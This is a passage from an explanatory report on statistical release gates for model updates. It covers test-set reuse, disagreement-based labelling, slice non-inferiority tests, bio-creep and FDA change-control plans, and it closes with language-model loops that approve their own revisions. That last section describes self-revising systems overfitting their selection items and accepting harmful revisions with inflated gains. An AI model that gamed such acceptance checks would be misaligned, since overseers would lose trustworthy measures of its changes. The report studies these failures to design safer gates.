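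The team also sets δ, the allowed probability of a wrong verdict, and H, the number of models the test set will judge. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one model's accuracy to within ε takes

ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

labels. With a tolerance of one point and a reliability of 0.9999 (so that δ = 0.0001), this is about 46,000. If the set judges 32 models and the developers never see the verdicts, the system replaces δ with δ/32, as in the Bonferroni correction, and needs about 63,000.

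If the developers do see each verdict, dividing δ by 32 isn't enough, because the later models depend on the test set, though only through the verdicts. The first model either passes or fails, so there are at most two possible second models, four possible third models, and 2^H − 1 possible models in all. The test set determines which of these the developers build, but it doesn't change the list. If the estimates are accurate for every model on the list, they are accurate for the ones the developers build. The system therefore replaces δ with δ/2^H.

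For 32 models the list has more than four billion entries, but the formula depends only on the logarithm of that number. The requirement rises to about 157,000 labels, an increase of about 3,500 for each additional verdict. A fresh test set for every model would take about two million labels in total. Lowering the reliability to 0.95 would only reduce the requirement to about 126,000, because most of the labels are needed to account for the feedback.

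These figures are for measuring one model's accuracy. A release gate depends on the difference between two models' accuracies, and the basic version of ease.ml/ci estimates each accuracy separately, to within half a point. The table gives the number of labels needed in both cases, at the same tolerance and reliability. The last column assumes the two models are known to disagree on at most 10% of items.

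| Models judged | One accuracy | Gain | Gain, at most 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 46,000 | 198,000 | 22,000 |
| 32, verdicts hidden | 63,000 | 267,000 | 29,000 |
| 32, verdicts shown | 157,000 | 642,000 | 67,000 |

Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical for many users, since two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. That is too few to certify one-point gains with the basic method, even if the team hides the verdicts.

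A team can use fewer labels if it shows developers the verdicts but replaces the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, the developers have seen only failures, so only one sequence of models is possible, and the test set needs the same number of labels as it would with hidden verdicts. After a model passes, the developers get the old test set as development data. This arrangement works well when the condition is hard to meet, such as a ten-point gain, because one set may last for many attempts. If most candidates pass, the team will need new sets frequently.

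### How much do the developers really learn?

The factor 2^H guards against the worst case, in which the developers exploit every verdict as fully as possible. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, consider the standard correction overly conservative when most modifications are beneficial or closely related to one another. If two successive models make nearly the same predictions, a test set that overstates one's performance will also overstate the other's, so the second test adds little new risk. The paper develops corrections that account for this correlation.

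The counting argument came from machine-learning competitions, where participants submit many entries and see a score each time. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. It also rounds scores to multiples of the margin. With a margin of one point, the announced score can improve only about 100 times, however many entries the participant submits, so the number of possible sequences of announced scores grows far more slowly than if every entry received its own score.

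With k entries and n test items, the Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3), while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard, the ordinary one soon became inaccurate and the Ladder showed only a small bias. But on real entries from a contest hosted by Kaggle, the two leaderboards were almost the same, because the participants had hardly overfitted. Overfitting to the test set is therefore a real danger when someone sets out to exploit it, but the danger may be much smaller when developers are only trying to improve their model.

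The protection weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with M accounts, keeping the error within ε requires on the order of M/ε³ test items. A similar problem would arise if several teams used the same certification set and shared what they learned from it.

### Labelling only the disagreements

The numbers in the last column of the table are lower because agreement between the models makes the gain less variable. Only disagreements affect the comparison, so the team can also run both models on unlabelled items and label only those on which they disagree. With 10% disagreement, Renggli and colleagues calculated that each new model would need 2,188 labels, or about three hours' work at five seconds per label. That figure is for a single test. A pool large enough for 32 tests with feedback has 67,000 items, of which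 up to 6,700 could need labels for the first model. Later models would need fewer new labels if they disagree with the incumbent on some of the same items.

They tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to recognize emotions in text, with 5,509 test items. The basic formula required 44,268 labels to measure gains within two points at a reliability of 0.998. Because successive models differed on at most 10% of predictions, the available items were enough. The developers wanted their last model accepted, but the system kept the seventh, which was consistent with how test accuracy had changed across the models.

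*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) extends this with a method called DISCERN. If a candidate disagrees with the incumbent on 0.4% of items, its accuracy can't be more than 0.4 percentage points lower. A team that tolerates a one-point drop can therefore approve the candidate without any labels, once the team has seen enough unlabelled traffic to be confident that the disagreement rate is below 1%. If the rate is higher, DISCERN labels a random sample of the disagreements and updates a confidence sequence for the drop in accuracy.

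If ρ is the disagreement rate and ε the tolerance, the variance of the paired difference is at most ρ, so the test needs a number of items proportional to ρ/ε². Only the disagreements need labels, and they make up a fraction ρ of the items, so the number of labels is proportional to ρ²/ε². Balachandran proved that no valid method can do fundamentally better. At 10% disagreement, a team needs about a tenth of the labels it would need if it labelled every item.

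In tests of DISCERN with a tolerance of one point, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. In the 163 audits where the models disagreed on more than 1% of items, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when every item was labeled. The 56% is partly due to the choice of updates, since many were retrained or compressed versions of simple classifiers and hardly ever disagreed with the originals. Language models fine-tuned for classification disagreed with their predecessors on up to 31% of items. Within 5,000 items, DISCERN also detected 98.6% of the updates that lost two points or more. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

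Approval without labels only shows that an update does little harm. The gain can't exceed the disagreement rate either, so the update can't be much of an improvement. This kind of approval suits a cheaper or faster version of the same model. To certify a real gain, the team has to label some of the examples on which the old and new models disagree.

The choice of which disagreements to label must not depend on the outcome. Labeling an item because a user complained about the answer biases the estimate. Another model may suggest suspicious items, as long as every disagreement keeps a known minimum chance of selection and the estimate is weighted accordingly. Poor suggestions then waste labels but don't invalidate the result.

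DISCERN avoids the problem of leaked verdicts because each audit uses new traffic. An audit needs a few hundred labels, which many teams could collect, but they would still have to divide the allowed error among successive releases. One main limit is that agreement between models has to guarantee equal scores. This excludes open-ended text, where two models rarely write the same answer and a judge has to grade each one. The other is that the population has to stay stable. When Balachandran made the traffic shift in sudden bursts, the nominal 95% confidence sequence missed the current average loss in 15.9% of runs. Restarting it every 2,000 items reduced the misses to 6.5% of the 2,000-item windows.

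## What if an update helps on average but harms one group or metric?

A gate that certifies only the average gain can release an update that performs much worse on one group. Suppose 90% of the company's mail is in English and 10% is in Spanish. A new spam filter is 2 points more accurate on English mail and 8 points less accurate on Spanish mail. Its average gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 point. A larger test set makes the filter more likely to pass, because the average gain is real.

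Real updates can be even more uneven. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests how well models recognize images whose parts have to be combined into a whole. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 2.93 points higher on average than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its score was 37 points higher on one of the 12 task families and 33 points lower on another. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) studied a language model for English and eight Indian languages. Further training raised its score by 36 points on a mathematics benchmark and by 12 on English reading comprehension, but lowered it by 19 on the Indian-language version of the same reading test, scored the same way. A differently trained version recovered the Indian-language scores but lost 13 to 14 points on coding and general knowledge. The two versions had nearly the same average over all tasks, so a gate based on that average could hardly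 have distinguished them.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns that in medicine, too, a combined outcome such as "heart attack, stroke or death" can improve while its most important component gets worse.

### Requiring every slice to pass

Teams usually require superiority on the target metric and non-inferiority on everything they want to protect. For the spam filter, the lower bound on the overall gain would have to be above zero, and the lower bounds for English and Spanish mail each above −1 point. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a general version for Spotify, in which at least one success metric must improve and every protected metric must be non-inferior. Without the superiority requirement, a candidate that is slightly worse on every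 slice could pass.

Testing many candidates requires a stricter α for each, so one might expect the same for many slices. But if every slice has to pass, each test can use the full α. To see why, suppose the candidate exceeds the tolerated loss on at least one slice, and call that slice s. The gate releases the candidate only if all slices pass, including s, so

P(release) ≤ P(slice s passes its test) ≤ α

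The other tests can only lower the probability of release. The argument holds for any number of slices and any dependence between their results.

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The null hypothesis is a union (slice 1 is harmed, or slice 2 is harmed, and so on), and the gate rejects it only in the intersection, when the test for every slice rejects. A team that tests several candidates still has to divide α among them, but it doesn't have to divide α further among the slices.

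A rule that releases a candidate if any one of several metrics improves needs a correction, because each metric is another chance to pass by luck. In the FDA's example, ten independent outcomes each have a 2.5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is about 22%. Schultzberg and colleagues' rule therefore corrects only for the number of success metrics. With five success metrics, ten protected metrics and α = 0.05, it tests each success metric at 0.01 and each protected metric at 0.05.

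Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, object that requiring every test to pass at α can be far stricter than intended. A drug with no effect on either of two independent outcomes would pass both tests at the 2.5% level only 0.06% of the time. Testing each outcome at 15.8% would raise this to 2.5%. They acknowledge that this adjustment wouldn't suit every situation. It would fail in the situation that slice tests are meant for. A new filter that is much better on English mail but just over the tolerance on Spanish mail would almost certainly pass the English test, so its chance of release would be about 15.8%, the rate allowed by the Spanish test.

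### More slices, less power

The simulation by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier for a single slice, also covered gates with up to 32 slices of 512 examples each. The harmful candidate regressed by slightly more than the tolerance on one slice and gained 0.08 on all the others. With 32 slices, the no-detected-harm rule, which blocks a candidate only if it finds a significant regression, released this candidate in 99.7% of trials. The exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. A second, safe candidate had a true gain of 0.01 on every slice. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each rule released each candidate.

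| Slices | Harmful candidate, no detected harm | Harmful candidate, exact test | Safe candidate, exact test | Safe candidate, exact test with α divided by the number of slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7 | 2.9 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| 8 | 98.9 | 2.6 | 69.4 | 15.7 |
| 32 | 99.7 | 2.6 | 23.9 | 0.0 |

The no-detected-harm rule is more likely to miss a single harmful slice when there are more slices to check. It divides α among its tests for harm to limit false alarms, so each test requires stronger evidence.

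The exact test keeps its guarantee but loses power as slices are added. If a candidate passes each of 32 independent slices with probability 0.95, it passes all of them with probability 0.95³², or about 0.19. The safe candidate's chance of release fell similarly, from 96% with one slice to 24% with 32. Dividing α by 32, which the guarantee doesn't require, would have reduced that chance to nearly zero. With 2,048 examples per slice instead of 512, the exact test released the safe candidate in every trial.

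A team can plan for this loss by dividing the allowed risk of rejecting a good candidate among the tests, as Schultzberg and colleagues recommend. For an 80% chance of passing all 32 slices, each test then needs 99.4% power. Under the normal approximation, that takes about 2.8 times as many examples per slice as a single test with 80% power. Without such planning, a candidate with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent metrics would pass all ten only 11% of the time. The FDA advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two main outcomes, because doing so reduces power.

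The test loses less power when the slices' errors are related. When Zhang and colleagues made all 32 slices share half of their random draws, the exact test released the safe candidate 63% of the time, and that rose to 96% when the slices shared all of them. It released the harmful candidate less than 3% of the time in both cases. Errors in several metrics measured on the same users are probably related too, so checking those metrics should reduce power less than checking 32 languages with separate test items.

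The team could also decide separately for each slice, for example by using the new filter for English mail and keeping the old one for Spanish. Similarly, Niehaus and colleagues note that a regulator could approve a drug for women without evidence that it works in men. But separate decisions require a correction, just as testing many candidates does. To keep the chance of any harmful release below 5% with 32 slices, the team would have to test each one at α/32.

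### Why every digit update failed

Zhang and colleagues' trials on handwritten digits show how much data a gate with many slices can need. Each digit was a slice, and the gate rejected all ten candidates. The researchers produced the candidates by training a small network further and blending its old and new weights. In the first five runs, they did the extra training only on the digits 0 to 4, to make the network forget the others. Its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%, but the blends chosen as candidates averaged about 95%. In five more runs, they trained it on all ten digits, and its accuracy rose to 95.9%.

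The gate had only about 36 certification images of each digit, so its Hoeffding bound had a margin of √(2 ln 20 / 36), or 41 percentage points. To stay within the three-point tolerance, a candidate would have needed an observed gain of 38 points on every digit, which is impossible if the incumbent is already right more than 90% of the time.

Reducing the margin to three points would take about 6,658 images per digit, or nearly 67,000 in all, but the whole dataset has only 1,797. Even with that many images, a candidate exactly as accurate as the incumbent would pass each digit's test only about half the time. An 80% chance of passing all ten tests would require about 31,000 images per digit, according to the paper's formula. This estimate is conservative because Hoeffding's bound is loose.

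A tighter bound would have lowered the requirement, but the updates would probably still have failed. If the networks agreed on all 36 images of a digit, the Gaffke bound on the gain would still be about −8 points. Even with no disagreements, bringing it within the tolerance would take at least 99 images per digit. A team with few examples per slice could merge some slices or collect more data for the rarest ones, but merging can hide the harm that the slices were meant to reveal.

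### Choosing the margin

A margin of zero would require proof of improvement on every slice, and a candidate that left a slice's true accuracy unchanged would pass that slice's test at most about 5% of the time. Most gates therefore have to tolerate some loss, and their guarantee covers only losses larger than the margin. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of examples required for a candidate that doesn't change a slice's true accuracy.

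When a sponsor wants to show that a drug is not meaningfully worse than an existing one, the European Medicines Agency's draft guideline starts from the loss that would matter to patients. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out such a loss, the sponsor should say so rather than choose an arbitrary margin that the trial can meet. Expected advantages, such as fewer side effects, don't justify a wider margin either. Regulators weigh those later, once the data have confirmed them.

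Some machine-learning studies instead let the precision of their measurements influence how much harm they accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of two points, which it describes as the smallest difference its 2,000 test items could resolve, and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes are more serious. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators that learn from their own judgments, sets the margin at half of the comparison method's benefit or two standard errors of the original model's score, whichever is larger. Under this second rule, a noisier benchmark can lead to a wider margin, which gives teams a reason to test on less data. A margin of half the benefit may also be too wide when the benefit is large.

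A generous margin can also let through a candidate that is clearly worse on one slice. Suppose the tolerance is two points, the estimated loss on a slice is one point and the standard error is 0.3. The lower bound on the gain is about −1.5 points, which is within the tolerance, so the slice passes. But the upper bound is about −0.5, which is strong evidence that the candidate is worse there. To catch such cases, Schultzberg and colleagues add a second test that blocks the release if any metric is significantly worse. This test can't replace the non-inferiority test because, like the no-detected-harm rule, it can miss real harm when data are scarce. Even losses within the margin can add up over many releases.

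Even with a well-chosen margin, poor test data can let a harmful update pass. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial that is bad at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike, which increases the risk of accepting the worse one. Random labelling errors have the same effect on a comparison of spam filters. Suppose the candidate's true loss on Spanish mail is 2.4 points and the tolerance is two. If a fifth of the labels were assigned by coin toss, neither filter could have an advantage on those messages, and the measured loss would average only 1.92 points. With enough data, the gate would almost certainly pass the candidate. Random errors make a superiority test harder to pass, so a team used to testing for improvements may overlook this danger.

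### Groups that nobody defined

The guarantee applies only to slices that the team defined before the test, and such a list can miss groups where the model does badly. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex, race and X-ray angle, but from 61% to 92% across 15 groups that an algorithm formed by clustering the test images. In the worst of these 15, the model diagnosed an enlarged heart in almost every patient, including 98% of those who didn't have one. Several of the 15 groups had no clear explanation in the records.

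Part of the wider range comes from the method, which used the model's own predictions to form the groups and so could put many of its false positives together. The share of patients with enlarged hearts also varied more between these groups. The study shows that a slice with acceptable average accuracy can contain a group with much worse results, so a gate that checks only the slice's average could miss a regression in such a group. It covered a single model, so it doesn't show that updates often harm hidden groups.

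A more direct approach for a release decision is to search for groups on which the two models differ, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) does for language models. The problem of the winner's estimate returns here, because the worst of thousands of possible groups will look bad partly by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports a combination of three text properties on which a language model had a 93% error rate, but treats it as a lead to investigate, not a confirmed weakness. A team can search its development data this way, add the most worrying groups to its list of slices, and test them on fresh certification data.

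Even checking every slice wouldn't protect individual cases. In the earlier 2,000-item example, the candidate gained two points overall but got 80 items wrong that the incumbent had got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined such reversals in six updates of open-weight language models. The old model's low confidence explained only some of them, and no single warning sign worked best on every kind of task. A customer who relies on particular answers would therefore need a separate regression test for those cases.

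## Can a series of approved updates make a system worse?

A gate limits the risk of one release, but a system in service may go through dozens of releases. Over a long series, the system can get worse in two ways, even if every test is valid.

Harmful updates that pass by chance can accumulate. If developers propose 20 harmful updates over time and test each on separate data at α = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%, the same as for 20 independent candidates tested at once. Real improvements can make up for these false releases. If half of 20 proposals would each gain a point and pass 80% of the time, and the other half would each lose a point and pass 5% of the time, the system gains about 7.5 points on average. False releases make a system worse overall mainly when few of the proposals are good.

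Tolerated losses also accumulate, even when no test makes an error. Suppose the gate tolerates a loss of one point and each candidate is 0.9 points worse than the version it replaces. Every candidate is within the margin and should pass, but after ten releases the system is nine points worse. More test data makes such candidates more likely to pass. If the two versions disagree on a tenth of the test items, a candidate that is 0.9 points worse passes only about 7% of the time with 2,000 items, because the lower bound is seldom within the margin, but about 80% of the time with 620,000 items.

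### Budgeting for false releases

A team can limit the probability of false releases over a whole series of updates by setting an error budget, a total allowed probability that it divides among the decisions. With 20 updates and a budget of 5%, an equal split (the Bonferroni correction) gives each test 0.25%.

If a series has no planned end, the shares of α have to shrink as it goes on. One choice is to test update number t at α/(t(t + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than α. With α = 0.05, the first update is tested at 2.5%, the tenth at 0.045% and the hundredth at 0.0005%. To certify the same gain with 80% power, the tenth test needs about 2.2 times as many items as the first, and the hundredth about 3.5 times as many.

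Under alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, each test uses some of the α budget and each discovery restores some. In exchange, the team accepts a weaker guarantee, which roughly limits the share of discoveries that are false rather than the chance of making even one false discovery.

No error budget protects against losses within the allowed margin, because releasing a candidate with such a loss isn't an error. Protection against these losses depends on which version the gate compares the candidate with.

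### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the decline in effectiveness that can occur when each new treatment only has to be non-inferior to the previous one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined the same risk in diagnostic software. The FDA had just proposed letting manufacturers release updates without further review if they followed a protocol agreed in advance, but it had not specified what rule the protocol should use to approve updates.

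The paper treats approval as a sequence of hypothesis tests. At each step the manufacturer proposes a new model, which may be worse than the current one, and the policy uses newly collected patient data to test the null hypothesis that the update is unacceptable. The two metrics are sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if it is better than a reference model on at least one metric and not worse by more than the margin on either.

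Requiring each update to improve one metric doesn't prevent a decline over several updates. Suppose the other metric may fall by up to five points. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both metrics by 1.25 points.

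Feng and colleagues considered two simple policies. Reset compares each candidate with the latest approved version, so it allows this kind of decline. Baseline compares each candidate with the original model, which keeps the system from falling more than a set margin below its starting performance unless a test gives a wrong result. But Baseline doesn't protect later progress. If updates have raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, Baseline will still accept a candidate at 81%.

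### Two policies with an error budget

The paper's other two policies, BAC ("bad approval count") and BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), compare a candidate with every version approved so far. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable relative to any of those versions. In the example of ten updates that each lose 0.9 points, the second update would put the model 1.8 points below the original, so approving it would be a bad approval. Unless a test gives a wrong result, no metric can fall more than one margin below its best earlier value.

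BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, for example to 0.2 over 15 steps. It combines three techniques:

- **Group-sequential testing.** The policy checks each candidate several times as data arrive, up to a maximum waiting time. It divides the candidate's share of the budget among these looks, much as Pocock's stricter significance levels do.
- **Gate-keeping.** The policy compares the candidate with the approved versions from oldest to newest, using the full share each time, and stops at the first failure. As with the blended spam filters tested in a fixed order, this needs no further correction. If the policy approves another model in the meantime, the waiting candidate has to pass a comparison with that one too.
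- **Alpha-investing.** Each candidate's share returns to the budget when its test drops out of the window.

If BAC spread an error budget of 0.2 evenly over 15 candidates, each would get about 0.013. With an infinite window, no share would ever return to the budget, and the policy would eventually have almost no statistical power. A finite window avoids this, but errors can still build up. Over 150 steps, the policy permits about two bad approvals on average.

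BABR also tests whether each candidate is superior to the current benchmark, which at first is the original model. A candidate that passes becomes the new benchmark and adds to the manufacturer's budget. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. At a limit of 0.2, a window with three expected new benchmarks allows 0.8 expected bad approvals, compared with 0.2 if there were none. If every approval added to the budget, a manufacturer could easily exploit the policy by alternating between two models that are each acceptable relative to the other.

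### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated classifiers with a five-point margin on both metrics and repeated each scenario 50 times. Reset and Baseline tested at the 5% level. BAC and BABR had a limit of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps. For comparison, a "blind" policy approved every update and a "fixed" policy kept the original model.

In the first scenario, the manufacturer kept trading one metric against the other, as described above, for 200 steps. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between worsening and improving every ten steps. In the third, the manufacturer retrained one model on a growing dataset. In the fourth, it always proposed a model that beat the approved one by four points on both metrics. The table gives sensitivity in percent, at the end of the first two scenarios and averaged over time in the other two.

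| Policy | Steady trading, final | Rises and falls, final | Growing data, average | Large gains, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Blind | not given | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

Under steady trading, Reset released about nine updates and ended about seven points below the original on both metrics. BAC and BABR released about one update each and lost about a point of sensitivity. Baseline also did well under steady trading, but when the proposals rose and fell, it approved about 42 updates and got worse as the proposals did. At its worst, Baseline averaged 6.3 bad approvals within one window, while Reset made almost none.

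The price of error control was delay. In the two scenarios with improving models, BAC and BABR averaged 1.4 to 1.8 points less sensitivity than Reset, because they approved good updates later. They had caught up by the end, according to the paper's table. (Its text reports a four-point gap between the final models of BABR and Reset in the last scenario, but the table puts both at 80.2%.)

These results show that bio-creep can happen, but not how common it is. Feng and colleagues designed the steady trading to exploit Reset, which did as well as any other policy when proposals just rose and fell. But they also give plausible reasons for a long run of slightly worse models, such as a manufacturer trying to make its software cheaper or simpler.

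### When patients or data change

All these guarantees assume a stable population. Feng and colleagues also simulated two kinds of change over time, using proposals that were always worse on average than the approved model. When the patients changed but the proposals stayed unacceptable throughout, BAC made an average of 0.02 bad approvals, well within its limit. But when the ranking of the models kept changing, some bad proposals looked better for a while and BAC approved them. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model left unchanged.

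Leaving the original unchanged isn't safe either, because its accuracy can decline as patients and medical practice change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) therefore proposes L2A ("learning to approve"), a method that learns how readily to approve updates. L2A runs several approval strategies side by side. One approves every update, one uses repeated t-tests, one was built for hostile and unpredictable change, and one never makes a prediction. When the software abstains, a doctor might decide or order another test, and L2A applies a fixed penalty δ for the abstention.

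All strategies start with equal weight. After each batch of labelled data, L2A multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ sets the learning speed, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the simulations, λ averaged 1.6. At that rate, a strategy with a loss of 0.1 on a batch gains about 38% in weight relative to one with a loss of 0.3. The software then abstains or combines the models' predictions according to these weights.

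Feng proved a bound on the average loss over the whole period, including the loss assigned to abstaining. With suitable settings, the expected average is at most δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. The bound holds whatever models the manufacturer proposes, and even if the population changes in response to the software. The main condition is that each model's expected loss stays within a known amount of its recent average.

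Unlike a gate's guarantee, this one doesn't limit the probability of a bad approval, and it is only as good as the alternative to making a prediction. In the simulations, δ equalled the original model's loss and ε was 0.6δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss 60% above the original's.

A version of L2A with 12 strategies matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in all four simulated settings. Repeated t-tests did well when the population was stable but badly when it shifted after each approval.

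Feng also tried the method on two real datasets. In the first, models predicted hospital deaths among more than 40,000 intensive-care patients over about ten years. The loss of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Blindly approving every quarterly update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while t-tests and L2A stayed around 0.08. In the second, models predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews. The error of the model without updates rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated t-tests did best there, and L2A came close. These results suggest that a cautious policy can reduce accuracy when retraining reliably helps, though nobody could have known beforehand that blind approval would work well.

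### What the FDA asks for

The FDA now lets manufacturers plan changes to AI-based devices through a predetermined change control plan, so they don't need to submit a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their impact.

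The guidance doesn't require any particular statistical standard for approving an update. Its recommendations are nonbinding, and the FDA's December 2024 version leaves the manufacturer to propose the metrics, acceptance criteria and statistical tests. One of its examples is a patient monitor that must produce significantly fewer false alarms while its sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's, but the margin is only a placeholder, "z%". The FDA still reviews each plan, and a manufacturer that departs from its authorized plan may need a new application.

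The 2024 text recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. This guards against more than either Reset or Baseline alone, but it still lets small losses accumulate. Suppose the margin is one point and updates have raised accuracy from 80% to 90%. Ten further updates could each lose 0.9 points, lowering accuracy to 81%, and each would still be within a point of its predecessor and above the original. BAC would usually block the second of these updates. The guidance also asks manufacturers to describe the cumulative impact of all planned changes, but they do so in the application, before any update exists.

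The recommendations on performance testing don't include an error budget across updates. If a change fails its test for a reason unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer may test it again. Retesting is reasonable when the test was faulty, but it also gives a bad update another chance to pass.

### An update made under a plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports on an update to Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan set a non-inferiority margin of ten points for both sensitivity and specificity, with one-sided tests at α = 0.05.

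The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The lower bounds of the 95% intervals for these gains were −1.2 and −0.5 percentage points, so the update passed easily.

It is less clear whether the new version is better. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published figures imply that the new one was right about eight of them. The exact test on these disagreements gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.055, so a gate that required proof of improvement at the 5% level would have narrowly rejected it. The paper's reported p-value of 1.00 comes from a test of how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 in both cases, not how often each was right.

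A ten-point margin is wide for software that detects 41% of cases. Two successive losses of nine points would reduce sensitivity to 23%. To prevent this, the plan also requires each update to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity. These fixed minimums stop permitted losses from accumulating indefinitely, though they wouldn't preserve any later gains.

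The same 300 patients had been in the study that supported the original version's authorization. Neither version was trained on them, but the developers already knew how the first version had scored. If the developers use these patients to judge a third and fourth version, the results will become less trustworthy, as with any reused test set.

Other regulators are moving in the same direction. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalized principles for such plans in August 2026, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. A proposed reform would add the plans to the European Union's medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* cautions that the plans cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee them.

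Most devices on the market still don't change without a controlled review. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for governing updates, counts more than 1,500 AI-based devices authorized in the United States by June 2026 and describes them as generally locked. It also notes that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. If a device did get slightly worse with each update, the manufacturer would have to detect it through its own monitoring.

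## How are language-model systems that revise themselves gated?

Some systems built on language models now propose and approve their own updates in a loop. In each round, a language model called the proposer reads the current version of the system and some examples of its failures, then writes a revision. The revision may change the system's prompt (the standing instructions its model receives with every task), the code around the model, or the settings for training the model's weights. An acceptance rule compares the revision with the current version and keeps one of them for the next round. The loop can run for hundreds of rounds without a person checking any of them, so the acceptance rule may be the only safeguard.

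### Keeping whatever scores higher

The most common rule is to score both versions on a small, fixed set of tasks and keep the revision if its score is higher. This is the point-estimate rule with a threshold of zero. If the set has 40 questions and the two versions disagree on a tenth of them on average, a revision that doesn't change true accuracy will still score higher about 40% of the time.

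Harmful revisions can pass too, and the ones that pass look much better than they are. In an example from Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a revision that lowers true performance by one standard error of the measurement passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain is on average 1.5 standard errors too high. This matters because most revisions do harm. When small Qwen models rewrote one-sentence instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction already in use. By the end of a run, a system that chose its revisions on 16 items scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on held-out ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

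*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the simple rule on three small models in loops that offered no large improvement. The models accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on separate questions. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE instead applies a betting test to the disagreements and accepts a revision only when the test's wealth reaches 1/α. It accepted less than one revision per run. When ZayxShawn planted one large, real improvement among the proposals, PACE accepted only that one.

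But a stricter rule doesn't always lead to a better system. Hu and Tang compared acceptance rules over whole runs, in four settings with eight runs each. With 16 items, two rules ended below the simple rule: one that chose a revision on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half, by 1.6 points, and a Bayesian rule, by 2.1 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. When two models sorted questions, the exact test at the 5% level missed 7 points of improvement with one model and 12 with the other, most of the available gain.

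One possible reason is that the loop scores every revision on the same items. If luck inflates the incumbent's score on these items, later revisions have to beat that inflated score, so the simple rule becomes stricter over time. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in", though their experiments don't isolate it as the cause. They recommend scoring the first and latest versions on items that the loop never uses for selection. With 64 such items, the reported gain was right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points.

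### Statistical Gödel Machines

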